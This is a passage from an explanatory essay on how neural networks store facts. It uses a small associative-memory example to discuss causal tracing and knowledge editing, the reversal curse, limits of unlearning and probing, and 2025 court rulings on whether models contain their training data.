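These experiments bear only indirectly on the internal structure of large networks. The apartment model was a short formula, and the radiologists read a language model's text, which may not describe how the model reached its diagnosis. None of the experiments compared networks with more and less interpretable internal structure. The apartment results do suggest that a long list of active features might overwhelm users.

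There is still a good case for using a readable model when mistakes are serious. Rudin argues, according to *Evaluating Explainable AI*, that people can directly understand an interpretable model's computations, whereas an explanation added afterwards is an approximation that may mislead them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also list benefits that their results don't contradict. A court could check that a sentencing model doesn't use race or a stand-in for it. Field workers could apply a simple rule without a computer. Engineers could find inputs on which a model will fail, as the researchers did when they saw from the apartment formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms.

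Most of these benefits come from inspecting the model before anyone relies on it, so the case for readable models doesn't depend on users catching individual errors, which the visible formula made harder. The readable model also doesn't have to be more accurate than the alternative, as long as easier inspection is worth any loss of accuracy. However, the argument applies to models that people can read in full, not to networks with only some readable units.

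Some writers reject the requirement even in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the view that clinicians don't need a detailed explanation of each result if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable. This view is persuasive when a hospital can test a tool on many patients like its own and keep checking the results. It is much less persuasive when outcomes take years to appear or the patients differ from those in the tests, because the hospital then can't tell from past accuracy alone whether the tool still works.

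## Stored facts and where storage metaphors mislead

People often describe a language model as a filing cabinet, a database or a compressed archive of its training text. Researchers also compare it to a key-value memory, in which one part of the network finds a fact and another part supplies it. Networks store facts differently from a filing cabinet, so a tidy network may not be as dependable as these comparisons suggest. A clerk with a well-labelled cabinet can see what is in it, find the right file and throw out a wrong one without disturbing the rest. Even a memory with four weights is enough to show why these advantages may not carry over to networks.

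### Two facts in the same four weights

A lookup table stores each entry at its own address. Looking up "Paris" returns "France", and the entry for "Tokyo" does not affect the answer.

An associative memory adds its entries together. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, describe a classic version in which each item has two vectors: a key **k**, used to find it, and a value **v**, which is its content. The memory multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value and adds the resulting grid to a single matrix of weights. For two items, the matrix is

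M = **k**₁ᵀ**v**₁ + **k**₂ᵀ**v**₂

Multiplying a query **q** by the matrix retrieves

**q**M = (**q**·**k**₁)**v**₁ + (**q**·**k**₂)**v**₂

The result is a mixture of both values, each weighted by the similarity between its key and the query. If the keys have length 1 and a dot product of 0.2, querying with the first key returns **v**₁ + 0.2**v**₂.

Suppose the key for Paris is (0.6, 0.8) and the key for Tokyo is (0.904, −0.428), so their dot product is 0.2. France is the value (1, 1) and Japan is (1, −1). The rows of the matrix are then (1.504, −0.304) and (0.372, 1.228). A query for Paris returns (1.2, 0.8), which is France plus 0.2 of Japan. This is nearer to France than to Japan, so a network that picks the nearest value answers correctly. With many stored pairs, small contributions like this can add up, as they do for features in superposition.

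Each of the four weights is a sum of contributions from both facts, so none of them stores Paris alone. Setting the first weight to zero changes both outputs, but Paris still comes out nearest to France and Tokyo nearest to Japan. Erasing a cell in a lookup table would delete one fact and leave the other intact.

Attention heads in language models add a step that favours the best-matching keys. Gershman and colleagues note that without noise, the ideal rule is to return only the value with the best-matching key, which is the closest an associative memory comes to a filing cabinet. But with noise, that rule can be fragile. If a garbled query has a similarity of 0.78 to the key Paris and 0.76 to the key Tokyo, the rule returns France alone, and a tiny disturbance that reverses the order makes it return Japan alone. A softer rule, with weights proportional to exp(10 × similarity), returns 55%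 France and 45% Japan, and the same disturbance only swaps the percentages. The softer answer is less tidy, but it changes less and shows that the match was close.

### An older argument about memory

Philosophers and psychologists argued about storage metaphors for human memory long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* lists containers people have compared memory to, including palaces, purses, bottles, dictionaries, tape recorders and junk boxes. In 1682 the natural philosopher Robert Hooke described ideas as material bodies laid along coils in the brain, each in its own space, and a separate mechanism that later fetches the one needed.

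Critics objected that the fetching mechanism would have to know which item to look for, which is the ability the theory was meant to explain. This objection has much less force against distributed storage, although other critics thought it counted against stored traces of any kind. In distributed storage, experiences change a shared set of connections, and remembering means rebuilding a pattern from a cue. *Philosophy and memory traces* (Sutton, 1998) follows this idea back to Descartes' account of fluids moving through the pores of the brain.

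Distributed storage can make a network less reliable because the network can return answers that were never stored. The encyclopedia quotes the observation that reconstructing an old state and making up a new one are the same process within a single network. A lookup table with no entry for Atlantis returns nothing, but the small memory above returns something for every query. If the key for Atlantis happens to be (1, 0), the result is (1.504, −0.304), and the nearest country is Japan. A language model that invents a plausible reference may be doing something similar, and someone who searched its stored facts for the false reference might not find it.

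Feldman (1986), *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, treated the choice between separate and distributed storage as a matter of degree, ranging from one neuron per concept to every neuron helping to represent every concept. Feldman rejected both extremes. His stronger objection to the first was that there are too few neurons to give one to every concept and every variation on it. A hundred neurons with one concept each can represent only 100 concepts, but the same neurons can form 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns if each is either on or off. He did not think the daily death of neurons ruled out giving each concept its own neuron, because three to five copies of each concept would give enough protection. He favoured a compact code in which each concept uses a small group of neurons.

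Feldman also considered the argument that the two extremes are equivalent because a change of axes turns one into the other. He replied that neurons apply thresholds to their outputs, which breaks the equivalence, much as zeroing negative activations limits how a layer can be rotated. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how widely a particular network spreads a fact.

### Finding a fact and editing it

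In a filing cabinet, a document has one place, and a clerk who wants to change the document has to go there. Kevin Meng and colleagues applied similar reasoning to language models in 2022. They developed causal tracing, which looks for the activations that carry a fact, and used the results to choose where to edit the model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe how tracing works on the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

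1. Run the model normally and record its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy version again, but copy in the original activations for one token at a few neighbouring layers, and see how far the probability recovers.

If it recovers to 0.5, those activations have restored (0.5 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or 54%, of what the noise removed. Repeating the third step for every token and layer produces a map of where the information seems to be.

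On average, the largest effects were in early-to-middle layers. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, therefore changes one weight matrix in the MLP at such a layer. It treats the matrix as an associative memory and gives the subject's key a new value, so that the model completes the prompt with a different city. In GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, ROME usually edits layer 6.

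Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact to particular layers helps in choosing where to edit it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one at nine different layers. Many facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers that engineers normally edit, yet edits in the usual layers still changed them. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

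These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. The main problem is that if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 can't show that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing results and edit success with other editing methods, models and datasets. Tracing did help predict success when they changed the editing task to match it, by having the edit restore the correct answer from a noisy prompt. Even then, an engineer would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always choose an early-to-middle layer.

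An edit can change a model's answer without changing the layer that stores the fact. Suppose layer 3 adds 5 points to "France" whenever the prompt mentions Paris, and layer 6 adds nothing. If an engineer makes layer 6 add 8 points to "Italy", the model will answer "Italy" because 8 is more than 5, but layer 3 still contains the original fact.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an even clearer example, though it concerns truthfulness instead of a single fact. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each chosen head's output. Wang and Veitch found that the same kind of change worked much less well on 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

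They then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. At the chosen heads, the best edit worked about as well as adjusting every layer, and it often did at random heads too. They also tried editing 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked as well as adjusting every layer. Probes could not read truthfulness well from any of those five heads. The original vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so they may have been poor edits for heads where the probes did badly.

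The single-head result is a little less extreme than it sounds, because each edit changed the output of one head but its strength could depend on the activations of all 32 heads in that layer. Still, the experiment shows that a successful edit is weak evidence of location unless researchers have tried hard to make edits work elsewhere.

According to the knowledge neuron thesis, particular MLP units store particular facts. Its supporters found that raising or lowering certain units' activations strengthened or weakened a model's expression of a fact. In a 2024 critique, *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues called the thesis an oversimplification at best. They used the same methods to find and edit units tied to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these". People don't normally call that choice a stored fact, so the methods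 seem to find patterns that influence the next word, whether or not those patterns amount to knowledge. Edits to facts also often failed to carry over to a reversed statement or a synonym. The critique shows that MLP weights are a small part of how a model produces a fact, not that they are unimportant.

### Facts that a model holds but cannot produce

The small memory maps the key for Paris to the value for France, but nothing in the calculation turns France back into Paris. The matrix does contain the information needed to go back, since multiplying it by France from the other side gives (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the key for Paris. A network that only runs forwards can't do that multiplication, though a person with the matrix can. This differs from a filing cabinet, where a clerk who knows that a file is inside can normally get it out.

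Language models have a similar weakness, which researchers call the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played but not which famous band first played there.

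Calderon and colleagues measured how often models store facts that they can't produce, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The newest models were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of these two tasks. They counted it as known if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions asked without the passage, two in each direction.

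GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts by this measure, but they could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. When they could reason before answering, they still failed on 11 to 12%.

The two definitions exaggerate the gap, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on any one task but as known only if it succeeds on all. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each test would be counted as storing 99% of the facts but knowing only 72%. The passages, which averaged 116 words, may also have contained clues that helped a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers. But the definitions can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 failed on 17% of its stored facts even when the questions ran in the original direction.

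The table shows the share of stored facts that each model recalled without reasoning, and how much reasoning helped it recall the rest.

| Model and comparison | Easier facts or questions | Harder facts or questions | Gap | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular and rare facts | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points | 12.5 points |
| GPT-5, original and reverse direction | 82.9% | 74% | 9 points | 2 points |

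Rarity made much less difference to storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. For models of this generation, the reversal curse is therefore a moderate problem that reasoning mostly removes, and rare facts are a bigger one.

In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than the others, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But with Oasis among the options, a model could also have found the answer by checking where each band first played, which needs only the original direction. The small memory can be searched the same way, by putting in every key and seeing which one returns France.

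In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This supports the view that many errors are failures of retrieval. An engineer who found a fact inside a model therefore still wouldn't know whether a user could get it out, because that also depends on the wording and direction of the question and on whether the model reasons first.

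### What remains after a deletion

Removing a file from a cabinet removes one document and leaves its neighbours alone. In an associative memory, even a perfect edit can affect other entries. To make Paris return a new value **v**ₙ, an engineer can replace the matrix with

M + **k**₁ᵀ(**v**ₙ − **k**₁M)

Paris now returns exactly **v**ₙ. The result for every other query also changes, by the size of the correction times the query's overlap with the key for Paris. If **v**ₙ is the value for Italy, (−1, 1), the result for Tokyo moves from (1.2, −0.8) to (0.76, −0.76), which is still nearest to Japan. But a city such as Marseille, whose key might overlap with that of Paris by 0.9, would get nine tenths of the correction, and its result could easily be nearest to Italy too. ROME uses statistics about how the model represents other subjects to limit this damage.

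Researchers who edit facts therefore test more than the edited sentence. Hase and colleagues separately scored whether an edit worked on paraphrases and whether it left similar subjects unchanged. For an edit about Paris, the second score compares the model's prediction for Marseille before and after the edit. An edit can also be too narrow. The model may place Paris in Italy and still answer that the Louvre is in France, because the edit did not update other facts that depend on where Paris is.

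Deleting knowledge is harder to check than changing it. Developers use unlearning methods to stop a model from producing private, copyrighted or dangerous information without retraining it from scratch. Most of these methods train the model further, which adds to the weights. Gershman and colleagues describe a proof that, after training by gradient descent, the weights of a single linear layer equal its starting weights plus one key-value pair for each training step. Later steps add new pairs without removing old ones.

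New pairs can cancel old ones exactly, which removes the information, but usually the match will be imperfect. Suppose engineers try to erase France by adding its negative under a key that overlaps with the original by 0.9. The original query then returns 0.1 of France instead of all of it. A reworded query that overlaps with the original key by 0.9 but with the new key by only 0.7 returns 0.2. The edit weakens the fact for both queries but leaves twice as much of it for the reworded one.

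Large models show the same general problem. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge by rewording the question, asking in another language or training the model on a small amount of text, sometimes on an unrelated subject. If the knowledge had been removed, training on unrelated text could not have restored it. Unlearning may still be enough for a company that controls all access to its model and only needs to stop ordinary users from getting an answer. It gives much weaker protection when anyone can download the weights and train them further.

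The results of Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter test for unlearning. A model that fails a direct question may still answer correctly when given the original passage, a list of options or a chance to reason first. Testers should try all three before concluding that a fact is gone.

### Information that the network ignores

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Many probing studies assume that the information they find is used, much as someone who finds a document in a filing cabinet might reasonably assume that the office uses it. But suppose a layer in a network that reads X-rays has one coordinate for bone density and one for the hospital's tag, and the next layer multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 0. A probe on the earlier layer can identify the hospital perfectly, even though the diagnosis doesn't depend on it at all.

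A network can carry information that it doesn't use, either because the information was in the input and no layer removed it or because it accompanies something useful. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested how common this is in a 2021 study of the language model BERT. They took grammatical properties that a probe could read from the activations, removed the information the probe relied on, and measured the effect on BERT's word predictions. The probe's accuracy did not predict how much worse they became. Similarly, in Wang and Veitch's experiment, the attention heads where a probe could best read truthfulness were not the only good places to change it, and some of the other good places were poor for reading it.

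When Wang and Veitch measured the probabilities that the model gave to fixed answers, rather than the text it wrote, the heads chosen by probes had a slight advantage. A probe may therefore have found something that matters for one kind of behaviour and not for another, so any claim that a network uses a piece of information has to specify the behaviour.

### What the metaphors get right

The storage metaphor is still partly accurate, because models can reproduce long passages from their training data word for word. A passage of several hundred words is far too specific for a model to produce by chance.

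Researchers can also measure how much a model holds. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented facts, so that they knew how much there was to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits of facts, or 1.75 gigabytes. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which leave nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and estimated about 3.6 bits per weight. The estimates differ partly because they count different things, but in both, capacity has a limit, as it does for a disk. Consistent with such a limit, the share of facts that the Gemma 3 models tested by Calderon and colleagues had failed to store fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion.

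Two courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In one case, GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters, had used simple requests to get the lyrics of nine German songs from ChatGPT, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, the court ruled on 11 November that the lyrics were physically fixed in the model because it could reproduce them, and that this was itself a copy under German law. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together likely words, but PwC's *LG München* reports that the court thought it made no difference if the model held the lyrics merely as probability values.

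The other case, *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), was about Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had trained partly on Getty Images' photographs. One question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" of the photographs. On 4 November, Joanna Smith, the judge at the High Court in London, decided that it was not. She accepted that exposure to the photographs had altered the weights, but found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). She described the weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training.

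The rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. The Munich court saw outputs that matched particular songs. Getty argued only that making the model had involved copying and that this was enough, not that the weights contained a copy of any particular photograph. A model can hold a few famous lyrics almost word for word and keep only general patterns from most of its other training data, so both descriptions could be true of different works in the same model. The courts also applied different laws.

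Neither decision is final. The GEMA case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. In a short High Court judgment from December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because reasonable lawyers could disagree about what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was taking the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's top court thinks Google may be legally responsible when answers from its Gemini model infringe copyright. That opinion concerns what a model produces, so a court could follow it without deciding what the weights contain.

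The Munich court established that the lyrics were in the model by comparing the model's output with the songs, without examining the weights. For verbatim text, such a match is very good evidence, and better than anything current tools could find by searching the weights for a song.

### Why a list of contents is not enough

The word "transparent" extends the container metaphor by suggesting that people could judge a network by looking inside it. For the small memory, they could list the contents completely and accurately: Paris is in France and Tokyo is in Japan. But a query for Paris, Texas, might have the key (0.8, 0.6), which is close to the key for Paris. The memory would then return (1.43, 0.49), and the nearest country to that output is France.

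Inspecting the stored facts would not reveal this mistake, because they are all correct. Seeing all four weights would not help much either without knowing how the memory uses them. The second number in any result equals the query's similarity to Paris minus its similarity to Tokyo, so the memory answers "France" when the query is nearer to Paris and "Japan" when it is nearer to Tokyo. This rule applies to every query, so it predicts the mistake about Texas. It also predicts that the memory will be right about Lyon if the key for Lyon is nearer to Paris.

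An account of a large network's computation can be useful even if it covers only one small behaviour. Gao and colleagues predicted their sparse model's mistake with long nested lists because they knew that its circuit took an average. An accurate label such as "detects opening brackets" would not have been enough to predict the error.
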